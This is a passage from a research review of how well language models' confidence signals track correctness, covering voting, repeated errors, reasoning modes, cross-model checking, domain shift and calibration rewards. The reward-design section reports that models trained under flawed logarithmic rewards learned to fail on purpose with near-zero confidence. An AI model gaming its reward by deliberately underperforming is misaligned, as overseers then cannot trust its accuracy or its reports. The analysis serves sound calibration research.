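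The argument fails if the wrong answers don't scatter. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of samples, one particular wrong answer in 60%, and other wrong answers in the remaining 10%. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but voting, which picks the most common answer among 64 samples, will almost always be wrong. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions, by up to 47 percentage points. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, because voting helped a great deal on a few of the other questions.

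A larger model can answer more consistently without being more accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 reached an agreement of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those, although its overall accuracy was about the same. Students collected the samples using their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. When Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions, GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than the smaller model's, and the two models were equally accurate.

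Part of this agreement comes from the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of questions. The model also chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever D contained.

In Ding's data, agreement still correlated positively with correctness in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. Bahuguna found one model, Llama-3-8B, that was less accurate at the highest level of agreement (28.6%) than at the lowest (30.4%). But the highest-agreement group had only 35 questions, and the model barely beat random guessing on the whole test, so its agreement seems uninformative rather than inversely related to accuracy.

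### Errors that survive fifteen samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took the model's most likely answer to a question, then drew 15 more samples with some randomness. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error.

In tests of nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and school science questions, larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer other errors. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones it repeats.

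Newer models show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose results Bahuguna summarises, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, using several rewordings of each instead of repeated samples. The models answered about nine in ten correctly, but 60% of their errors had an agreement of at least 0.8 across the rewordings, which is about 6 confident errors per 100 questions. Even if all 90 right answers also reached 0.8, accepting only answers at or above that level would keep 96 answers and reduce the error rate only from 10% to about 6%.

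Tan and colleagues then tested how well four confidence signals separated right answers from each type of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of questions.

| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46 to 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
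| Probe | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.96 |

The figures for semantic entropy look like a dramatic inversion, but they follow almost entirely from the definition. Every self-consistent error has a semantic entropy of zero, so no right answer can have higher confidence, and the best it can do is tie. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers that also have zero entropy, so if 80% of them do, it is 0.40. (Two of the eight figures are slightly above 0.5, so the entropy score must have differed a little from the count that defined the errors.)

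The drop in the other signals is more telling, because none of them counts repeated answers. The selection still affects token probability somewhat, since an answer that appears in all 15 samples usually has a high probability. P(True) and the probe have no such direct link. Averaged over the eight tests, P(True) fell from 0.79 on other errors to 0.66 on self-consistent ones, and the probe fell from 0.91 to 0.81. Both remained informative, so the model's activations can contain some evidence of a mistake even when the model makes it every time.

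A model can repeat a wrong answer as reliably as a right one, and only the answer key separates the two. Before checking the key, someone could identify only the full set of questions on which every sample agrees. Agreement is the same for every answer in that set, so it cannot rank them, and a system would need another signal to find the errors.

### Reasoning on and off in the same model

Tan and colleagues left open why models repeat some errors and not others. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested one possible influence, whether a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Models trained to reason usually also differ from other models in their data and training, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3 models avoid this problem because a setting in the prompt template turns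 reasoning on or off without changing the model's weights (its learned parameters).

Althoubi sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 questions from five tests under each of eight model settings, for 74,944 samples in total. Four settings use Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with reasoning on and off. The other four use Olmo and Gemma models without such a switch.

To measure how much a model repeats its errors, Althoubi used a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one question are the same:

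C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give a particular wrong answer a. Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong, with four giving the same answer and the other two each giving a different one. The index is then (4 × 3 + 0 + 0) ÷ (6 × 5) = 0.4. It would be 1 if all six wrong answers were the same and 0 if they were all different.

| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
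|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (up to ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, and four of the ten confidence intervals include zero, so the evidence is mainly the consistent direction of the change.

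A model makes fewer errors with reasoning on, and the questions it still gets wrong may be ones with an especially tempting wrong answer. To test whether this explains the effect, Althoubi repeated the analysis using only questions on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. One comparison had too few such questions, but the index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.124, so the difference in questions explains little of the effect.

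#### Fewer hard questions

Reasoning also reduces the number of questions on which concentrated errors could make voting less helpful. If most samples are right, the most common answer will be right however the errors are distributed. Althoubi counted the questions on which fewer than half the samples were right. Averaged over the ten comparisons, their share fell from 36.9% with reasoning off to 13.6% with it on.

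The two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, taking the most common of eight answers instead of a single answer removed about a quarter of the errors on average, both in the four model settings with reasoning and in the four without. Concentration may do harm on the hard questions that remain. When only a minority of samples were right, the right answer still won the vote 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without, but this difference is based on few questions and could be due to chance.

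Agreement also remained a good signal in both modes, though it was somewhat less informative with reasoning on. On the four tests other than MATH-500, turning reasoning on lowered agreement's AUROC from 0.869 to 0.805 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.893 to 0.830 for Qwen3-32B. It also made the models' answers much more accurate.

### Answer probability after a chain of reasoning

Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts correctness from a weighted sum of six signals, including agreement, output length and the log-probability of the final answer. For Qwen3-8B, turning reasoning on reversed the sign of the weight on answer log-probability, from +0.129 to −0.176. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes, at −0.080 with reasoning off and −0.379 with it on. It was also negative for both Olmo models, which reason, and positive for both Gemma models, which do not.

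Althoubi interprets the reversal at 8B as meaning that, with reasoning on, higher confidence in the final answer predicts a wrong answer, but the weights support a narrower claim. A weight in a combined formula describes what a signal adds once the other five are known, so a negative weight means that among answers with similar agreement, length and so on, a higher log-probability went with more errors. Log-probability could still be higher for right answers overall. Suppose the formula had only agreement and log-probability, both on the same scale, with a correlation of 0.8 between them and a weight of 1 on agreement. The net relation between log-probability and correctness would then be proportional to 0.8 − 0.176 = 0.624, which is positive. The finding is a reason not to reuse one formula for different models, but it does not establish an inverted region.

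Althoubi attributes this to the chain of reasoning, which has usually settled on an answer before the model writes it down. The probability of the final token then shows how firmly the reasoning led to that answer, and faulty reasoning can lead to a wrong answer as firmly as sound reasoning leads to a right one.

Bahuguna's measurements fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B was not trained as a reasoning model, but it writes out its steps before choosing an option. Even when a sampled answer differed from the majority answer to the same question, the model typically gave the chosen letter a probability more than 700 million times that of the next-best letter. Two samples for the same question can therefore give different answers, each with near certainty.

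Answer probability still weakly predicted correctness across questions. Bahuguna found that 82% of right samples and 76% of wrong ones had odds above about 22,000 to one. Within a single question, right samples were no more likely than wrong ones to pass that threshold. A report that "token probability predicts correctness" can therefore be true across a whole test even if token probability doesn't help to choose between conflicting answers to the same question.

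### Confidence as commitment to an answer

Stated confidence may also reflect how firmly a model has settled on its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probability predicted the choice and correctness about equally well.

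That difference could arise even if stated confidence were only an imperfect estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer it rated below some threshold, its ratings would perfectly predict which answers it withheld. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for, and tested the remainder in the four models that did not use reasoning. The remainder still predicted which answers the models withheld (median AUROC 0.64), but not which were correct (median 0.49, range 0.40 to 0.58).

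The remainder ran opposite to accuracy in some tests, but full stated confidence never did, with an AUROC for correctness between 0.51 and 0.77 across the 46 combinations. As with Althoubi's weights, the reversal appears only after accounting for another signal, so someone using the model's ratings unadjusted would not encounter it.

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations from just after it had answered, before the prompt mentioned any choice. A probe trained to predict whether the model would later keep its answer reached an AUROC of about 0.94, while one trained to predict correctness reached only 0.66. Much of what determines whether the model will keep an answer is therefore already present when it finishes writing it.

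#### Swapping the answer

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether the truth of an answer affects the confidence a model reports in it. Small Qwen and Llama models answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. Before asking for the rating, the researchers replaced the model's wrong answer in the conversation with the right one. Confidence fell in many cases, and they used those cases to trace which parts of the network produced the high rating.

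They then tried other replacements in Qwen2.5-3B. In one example, the model had wrongly answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The table shows the average change in the model's internal preference for high ratings over low ones, measured as a difference in logits.

| Replacement | Example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| The right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
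| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Replacing the wrong answer with the correct answer lowered confidence about as much as replacing it with nonsense. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this part of the network responds to whether the answer is the one the model gave, but responds little to whether it is correct.

The choice of cases limits that conclusion. The researchers chose errors for which inserting the right answer sharply reduced confidence, and set aside a group for which it increased confidence. The parts of the network most responsible for the increase did not overlap with those responsible for the decrease. The experiment shows that some confident errors come from a mechanism insensitive to truth, but it cannot show that stated confidence is insensitive to truth in general.

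Weakening this mechanism also made the models less overconfident. On PopQA, it reduced Qwen2.5-3B's calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11. That doesn't show that the model became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

#### Errors that a model can recognise

Stated confidence can nevertheless help find errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. Token probability predicted the model's yes-or-no verdict with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.832. Among wrong answers, the AUROC for predicting which ones the model would reject was 0.737 for stated confidence and 0.481 for token probability.

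These figures are for predicting the model's verdict on its answer, not whether the answer was right. Stated confidence predicted correctness no better than token probability did. The result is therefore compatible with the idea that stated confidence tracks commitment, since a model that judges its own answer is also deciding whether to keep it.

But Gemma's verdicts were quite informative about whether its answers were right. It rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones. Since about three quarters of its answers were right, roughly 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. When Gemma could then answer again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. A signal that tracks commitment is useful to the extent that the model drops its wrong answers and keeps its right ones. The weakness is that Gemma confirmed the other 68% of its wrong answers.

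Self-assessment can do worse than this in a very small model. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) calculated P(True) for 192,512 answers by Qwen3-1.7B to MMLU-Pro questions and found an AUROC of 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The quarter of answers with the highest P(True) were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all answers. The inversion is small, but with about 12,000 questions it is unlikely to be due to chance. The answers were sampled with high randomness, and the paper treats the result as specific to that model and setting.

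### Checking answers with a second model

If a model confirms most of its own repeated errors, another model might do better. Tan and colleagues built a cross-model probe to test this. They gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, called the verifier, and trained a probe on the verifier's activations. They then combined its score with that of an ordinary probe on the first model:

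score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the verifier

The researchers chose λ, a number between 0 and 1, by testing different values on separate questions. For self-consistent errors, the combined probe raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86. The gain was larger, from 0.75 to 0.83, when they tested the probes on a question set not used in training, such as trivia for probes trained on science.

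Some of this gain probably comes from using a verifier with more knowledge. With Qwen2.5-7B as the first model, its own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors in science. A Llama verifier with 70 billion parameters raised this to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, meaning the first model's probe added nothing. But a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters also raised the AUROC, to 0.845, so a second model can help without being larger.

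Tan and colleagues had expected a verifier to help because different models seemed to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They concluded that such errors rarely overlap between models.

#### Why 9.6% understates the overlap

That percentage is low partly because the count is strict. Llama had to get the question wrong, give the same wrong answer as Qwen, and repeat it in every sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Llama was wrong on 40% of those questions, gave Qwen's answer in 60% of those cases, and repeated it every time in 40% of those. The overlap would be 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 9.6%. So two models can have a low overlap even if they usually make the same mistake when both are wrong.

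Larger comparisons suggest that different models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

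Ding found signs of the same overlap among confident errors. On 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Their general preferences for certain letters would have produced about 5 such matches. Both models usually had high agreement on the errors they shared. Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest a similar overlap between GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

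Mistakes in the answer keys account for some of this. All four models in Ding's comparison were wrong on six of the 46 questions, and on one of these every model chose D although the key listed B. If the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to make the same "error", which may partly explain why better models' errors look more alike.

Shared errors limit the benefit of having models vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The most common answer among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If errors were independent, 15 models that were each only 70% accurate would produce a correct majority about 95% of the time.

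#### What agreement between two models is worth

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses three numbers to describe a panel of models: their average accuracy, the correlation between their errors, and the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the same wrong answer that the others tend to give. Correlated errors make two models more likely to be wrong together, and a tendency toward the same wrong answer makes them more likely to agree when they are.

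Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%. If they also choose among the wrong options at random, they give the same wrong answer on 3% of questions. They therefore agree on 52% of questions, and the answer they share is right in 94% of those cases.

Now suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.47, which *FORUM* (2026) reports for models from different families locating objects in images. Both models are then right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 19%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, as on the first of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards, they agree on a wrong answer on 11% of all questions. When they agree, they are right about 84% of the time, which is still better than 70%, but their error rate is 16% instead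 of 6%.

The same example also shows why published overlap figures are hard to compare. Kim and colleagues' measure gives 60% because it counts only questions that both models get wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts every question that at least one model gets wrong, which would give an overlap of about 28%.

Disagreement between models can be more useful than agreement because it can expose errors that one model repeats. *FORUM* reports that in the image task, answers that one model gave consistently but the other models contradicted were right only 33.3% of the time. Resampling the first model would not have flagged those answers, but comparing them with a second model's answers does, unless both models make the same mistake.

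## Confidence after fine-tuning and on unfamiliar data

A confidence signal that works when developers test it can later stop working because the inputs change, for example when a model fine-tuned (trained further on specialised examples) on one kind of text starts receiving another. It can also stop working when developers keep training the model but still use a confidence estimator they built for an earlier version. The training objective can also affect confidence directly, by rewarding or ignoring the model's stated certainty. Researchers describe all three as shift or calibration problems, but the evidence for each is different.

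### From financial filings to news and tweets

Zheng, Li and colleagues studied models that find the names of people, organisations and places in a sentence (*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, 2026). They fine-tuned the models on 1,014 sentences from US financial filings, then tested them on about 300 sentences each from filings, financial news and tweets on general topics. Their main model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model that writes out a list of names. They also tested BERT, an older type of network that labels each word.

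The table gives the AUROC for telling correctly extracted names from incorrect ones. Whole-answer probability averages over every token the model wrote, while name probability uses only the name's tokens.

| Signal | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, whole-answer probability | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Qwen, name probability | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Qwen, agreement over five samples | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |
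| BERT, probability of its labels | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |

Whole-answer probability was Qwen's best signal on filings but its worst of these three on news and tweets. Someone who chose a signal by testing on filings would have chosen badly for those texts. BERT's signal fell even further, from excellent to weak.

A confidence gate based on name probability was still useful on news. It reduced the share of sentences with at least one error from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%, but only when it kept a small share of sentences. On filings, the error rate was below 2% among the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence, compared with 34.3% overall. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no signal isolated a useful group of correct ones.

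#### Why formatting props up whole-answer probability

Qwen wrote its answers in JSON, which surrounds each name with brackets, quotation marks and field labels. Once a model has learned the format, it gives these tokens a probability close to 1 whatever the sentence is about. These tokens make up most of the answer, so they keep the answer's average token probability high even when the model gives the name a low probability. On tweets, average whole-answer probability stayed above 0.9 even for wrong answers.

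Formatting changes the order of the scores because it makes up a larger share of some answers than others. A high average alone wouldn't affect AUROC, which depends only on that order. Suppose each answer has 20 formatting tokens, each with a probability of 1. One answer has a two-token name with a probability of 0.4 per token, and another has a five-token name with 0.5 per token. Averaging the log probabilities and exponentiating the result gives the first answer a score of 0.4^(2/22), or 0.92, and the second 0.5^(5/25), or 0.87, so the first scores higher even though its name has a lower probability per token.

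Zheng and colleagues say this explanation is consistent with their results, but they did not test it by changing the format. It also doesn't explain why whole-answer probability did best on filings. Perhaps the formatting tokens carry information there, since after each name the model must either close the list or add another entry. Formatting can also hurt even when the domain stays the same, as it did for Alves and Vermeersch.

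The advantage of name probability may not extend to larger models. In a single training run with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC of name probability fell from 0.819 on filings to 0.638 on tweets. The AUROC of whole-answer probability fell less, from 0.764 to 0.637, so the two were nearly equal on tweets.

#### A reversal at the top

Agreement had the steadiest AUROC and the best calibration of Qwen's signals, with a calibration error of 0.10 to 0.12. At low and middle levels, accuracy rose with agreement roughly as it should. But on both news and tweets, accuracy fell in the highest band, where agreement was complete or nearly complete.

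A model can have an overall AUROC of 0.67 or 0.68 despite such a reversal. Suppose a model extracts 500 names over five samples, with 100 names appearing in exactly one sample, 100 in exactly two, and so on up to five. If 10, 20, 40, 60 and 45 names in these groups are correct, respectively, the AUROC is 0.69. Accepting names that appear in at least four samples gives an accuracy of 52.5%, but requiring all five lowers it to 45%.

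The tweets that Zheng and colleagues read by hand suggest that the model's confident mistakes came from its tendency to treat prominent capitalised words as people or organisations. It did so in all five samples, so agreement measured how stable that tendency was. This is the problem of repeated errors again, but here the rule had worked on filings and produced mistakes once the inputs changed.

News and tweets are regions in the strict sense, but confidence on them was still informative overall, though less so, and reversed only in the top band. About 300 sentences per test is a small sample for comparing bands, and the researchers warn that such binned estimates can be unstable. The three sources also differ in topic, date, labelling and number of names, so the study can't show which difference made confidence less reliable.

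Low confidence still helped identify one serious type of error, in which Qwen extracted names that did not appear in the sentence. On tweets, 67% of these invented names were in the third of answers with the lowest name probability, about twice what an even spread would give. On news, the figure was only 39%. For inputs as unfamiliar as the tweets, the researchers recommend screening for the shift before using any gate, although they didn't build such a screen.

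### Keeping an estimator while the model learns

Suppose a developer trains a confidence estimator on a model's graded answers, then trains the model further on new text. The model now correctly answers some questions it used to get wrong. A good estimator should give higher confidence to the newly correct answers without needing a new set of graded examples. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) call this requirement persistent calibration in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*.

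They tested it on checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training, from Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Marin (8 billion). Their estimator was a small set of added weights that taught the model to rate an answer from 0 to 9. They trained the estimator on early checkpoints and tested it on later ones, using trivia questions from TriviaQA and the quiz show Jeopardy.

#### Why question difficulty cannot help

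An ordinary test makes this look easier than it is. Models learn common facts early and rarely forget them, but may never learn obscure ones, so successive checkpoints mostly get the same questions right. The researchers demonstrated this by reusing an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers as the confidence scores for later checkpoints. The reused scores had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.85, even though they were produced without using the later checkpoints or their answers.

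To remove this advantage, Wang and colleagues built knowledge contrast sets. Each set contains only the questions that one of two checkpoints answers correctly and the other answers incorrectly. For Marin on Jeopardy, for example, this left about 600 of 4,998 questions for each pair of checkpoints used.

Difficulty is a property of the question, so an estimator that relies only on difficulty must give both checkpoints the same confidence. If it gives a question 0.7, one right answer and one wrong answer both receive 0.7. Because this happens for every question in the set, right and wrong answers have identical distributions of confidence, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. An estimator that relies only on topic, length or any other feature of the question also has an AUROC of 0.5, for the same reason.

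Before calculating the AUROC, the researchers also adjust for the fact that exactly one answer in each pair is right. If the two confidences are p₁ and p₂, the adjusted confidence in the first answer is

p₁(1 − p₂) ÷ [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

Confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.73 and 0.27, and two equal confidences always become 0.5 each.

The next table gives the results on Jeopardy. Agreement here is the total probability of the likely answers that share the top answer's meaning, rather than a count of samples. The last column shows an estimator trained on graded answers from the tested checkpoints, which a developer trying to avoid regrading would not have.

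| Model and questions | Agreement | Estimator from earlier checkpoints | Estimator from tested checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, all | 0.873 | 0.871 | 0.888 |
| Olmo 7B, contrast | 0.741 | 0.821 | 0.855 |
| Marin 8B, all | 0.886 | 0.834 | 0.890 |
| Marin 8B, contrast | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.825 |
| Olmo 32B, all | 0.893 | 0.860 | 0.894 |
| Olmo 32B, contrast | 0.754 | 0.757 | 0.840 |

Marin's agreement nearly matched that of the estimator with the extra grading on the full set of questions (0.886 against 0.890), but was clearly lower on the contrast sets (0.760 against 0.825). Confidence responded to each checkpoint's knowledge but missed more of it than the full-set figure showed.

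Even 0.760 is somewhat inflated, because later checkpoints are more often right. A rule that always gives the later checkpoint more confidence scores 0.735 without looking at the answers. The researchers therefore also report a figure that weights knowledge gained and knowledge lost equally. On that measure, agreement gave the right answer more confidence in about 67% of pairs, compared with 73% for the estimator trained on the tested checkpoints.

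Some of what remains may not be self-knowledge. When an earlier Marin checkpoint judged the later ones' Jeopardy answers, its AUROC on the contrast sets was 0.806, higher than the 0.760 from the later checkpoints' own agreement. An earlier checkpoint can do this if it has learned the right answer, or if it only rates the wrong one as unlikely. In the other five combinations of model and question set, the tested checkpoint's own agreement did better.

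#### Training on several checkpoints

An estimator trained on one checkpoint may pick up features that exist only in that version. Wang and colleagues trained an estimator on correct labels for one checkpoint and random labels for the next. It generally failed on the second checkpoint but worked as well as before on the first. A developer who tests an estimator only on the current model might therefore not notice that it would fail on the next one.

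Training a single estimator on several early checkpoints should favour features that persist through training. For Marin on Jeopardy, this raised contrast-set AUROC from 0.562 to 0.759, and the balanced share of pairs ranked correctly from 62% to 70%. On TriviaQA, Marin's AUROC rose almost as much, from 0.642 to 0.806, but its balanced share stayed at 61%, so most of the AUROC gain must have come from giving later checkpoints higher confidence overall. Olmo 7B's AUROC on TriviaQA did not improve (0.750 before, 0.748 after).

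An old estimator can still work well after the model is trained further. One trained when Olmo 7B was 10% of the way through its initial training had an AUROC of 0.870 on the finished model's TriviaQA answers, compared with 0.885 for one trained on the finished model. The estimator trained on the finished model scored only 0.671 when applied to the early checkpoint. The researchers suggest that features present early in training tend to persist, whereas an estimator built later may depend on features the early model lacks.

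Using a separate model to estimate confidence also only partly solves the problem. An estimator based on Qwen3-8B matched the best estimator for Olmo 7B on the TriviaQA contrast sets (0.808 against 0.795) but fell well behind for Olmo 32B (0.727 against 0.827). Qwen gave fewer correct answers on the larger model's contrast sets. A fixed verifier can therefore become less useful as the model it checks improves.

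Changing the subject of the questions hurt the estimators more than changing the checkpoint. On biomedical questions, even estimators trained on the tested checkpoints lost most of their advantage, and the lowest contrast-set AUROC was 0.539, which is close to chance. No estimator's AUROC fell below 0.5.

### Rewarding only correct answers

The reward used in training can also change a model's confidence. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) reports that studies from 2022 and 2023 found models trained on human preferences to be less well calibrated than their base models. Much recent training instead has the model attempt mathematics or programming problems, and a program checks each answer and assigns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

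This scheme doesn't penalize wrong guesses. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, and declining to answer earns 0. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. A model trained this way can also come to put most of its probability on a single output (*Reaching Beyond the Mode*, 2026).

The reward permits this concentration but doesn't require it. The model's expected reward is the total probability of all its right answers, so spreading probability over several right answers earns as much as putting it all on one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents the concentration as a mathematical consequence of the reward, but its argument doesn't establish that much.

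In their experiments, they trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode off, on mathematics problems. Its average confidence on problems from the AIME competition rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. The following table averages the results over five mathematics tests.

| Signal and training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
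| Token probability, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

Calibration error went down for both signals, mainly because the model became much more accurate. But both signals also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence ended up close to uninformative. A developer who monitored only calibration error would have recorded an improvement. (The researchers emphasise a different measure, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probability but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence.)

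On MATH-500, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.566 to 0.475. The trained model got only about 12% of the 500 problems wrong, too few errors to reliably distinguish 0.475 from chance (0.5). On the other four tests, AUROC stayed between 0.519 and 0.568. The training made stated confidence less informative, but there is no good evidence that it made confidence run opposite to accuracy.

### Rewarding honest confidence

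One remedy is to include stated confidence in the reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, analyse schemes that pay f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c)

One scheme subtracts the Brier score from the reward for correctness. A model that states confidence c receives f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² if its answer is right and g(c) = −c² if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when c equals p, where it equals p². The scheme therefore rewards the model both for stating its confidence honestly and for giving answers that are more likely to be right.

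A scheme can encourage honest confidence and still reward deliberate failure. One example gives f(c) = 1 + log c for a correct answer and g(c) = log(1 − c) for a wrong one. Honest confidence is again the best choice for any given answer. But a model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.7 log 0.7, or about −0.31. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence near zero, it gets about 0. Under this scheme, a model does better to fail on purpose whenever its chance of success is below about 65%. Under the Brier scheme, the same 30% chance gives an expected reward of 0.09, so trying is better.

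Tan, Lin and colleagues prove that a scheme must meet two conditions to avoid this. First, the ratios f′(c) ÷ (c − 1) and g′(c) ÷ c must be equal and never positive, which makes honest confidence optimal. Second, as confidence approaches zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The logarithmic scheme breaks the second condition because log c falls without limit as c approaches zero. In their experiments on realistic datasets, models trained with faulty schemes learned to fail selectively, while the sound schemes were resistant to this.

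*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found an extreme case in a toy prediction task. With a logarithmic reward, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy and calibration error were both 0.00. With the Brier reward, it reached an accuracy of 34.4% and a calibration error of 0.02.

On mathematics, the Brier approach reversed much of the harm that rewarding correctness alone did to stated confidence. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.753 with the Brier approach, compared with 0.532 when only correctness was rewarded. The Brier approach had a calibration error of 0.139 and an accuracy of 56.5%. The loss in accuracy was larger on the hardest problems, with 32.8% on the 2024 AIME compared with 40.0% when the reward ignored confidence.

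The researchers attribute this drawback to a conflict between the two goals. If right answers tend to have higher confidence, making them more likely also raises average confidence, which should fall in an overconfident model. Their proof doesn't account for higher accuracy also narrowing the gap between confidence and accuracy. Still, separating the goals worked well in practice. They rewarded the solution tokens only for correctness, and the confidence-statement tokens only for matching a target that combined the model's accuracy over several attempts with whether that particular answer was right. With this method, average accuracy was 60.8% and calibration error was 0.128. AUROC on the two AIME tests was 0.914 and 0.951, although each year's competition has only 30 problems.

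Such training reinforces the better of the responses a model already produces, so it can have trouble getting started if the model nearly always states the same high confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first teaching the model to use a wider range of confidence values, with targets based on its own sampled answers. The paper reports better calibration and ranking across 16 benchmarks.

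### Rewarding agreement

When no answer key is available, developers can sample several answers and reward those that match the majority. This trains the model to agree with itself, so agreement becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on AIME problems. The majority's share of the samples rose much faster than when they rewarded correct answers. The share soon reached its limit, and accuracy levelled off at around the same time.

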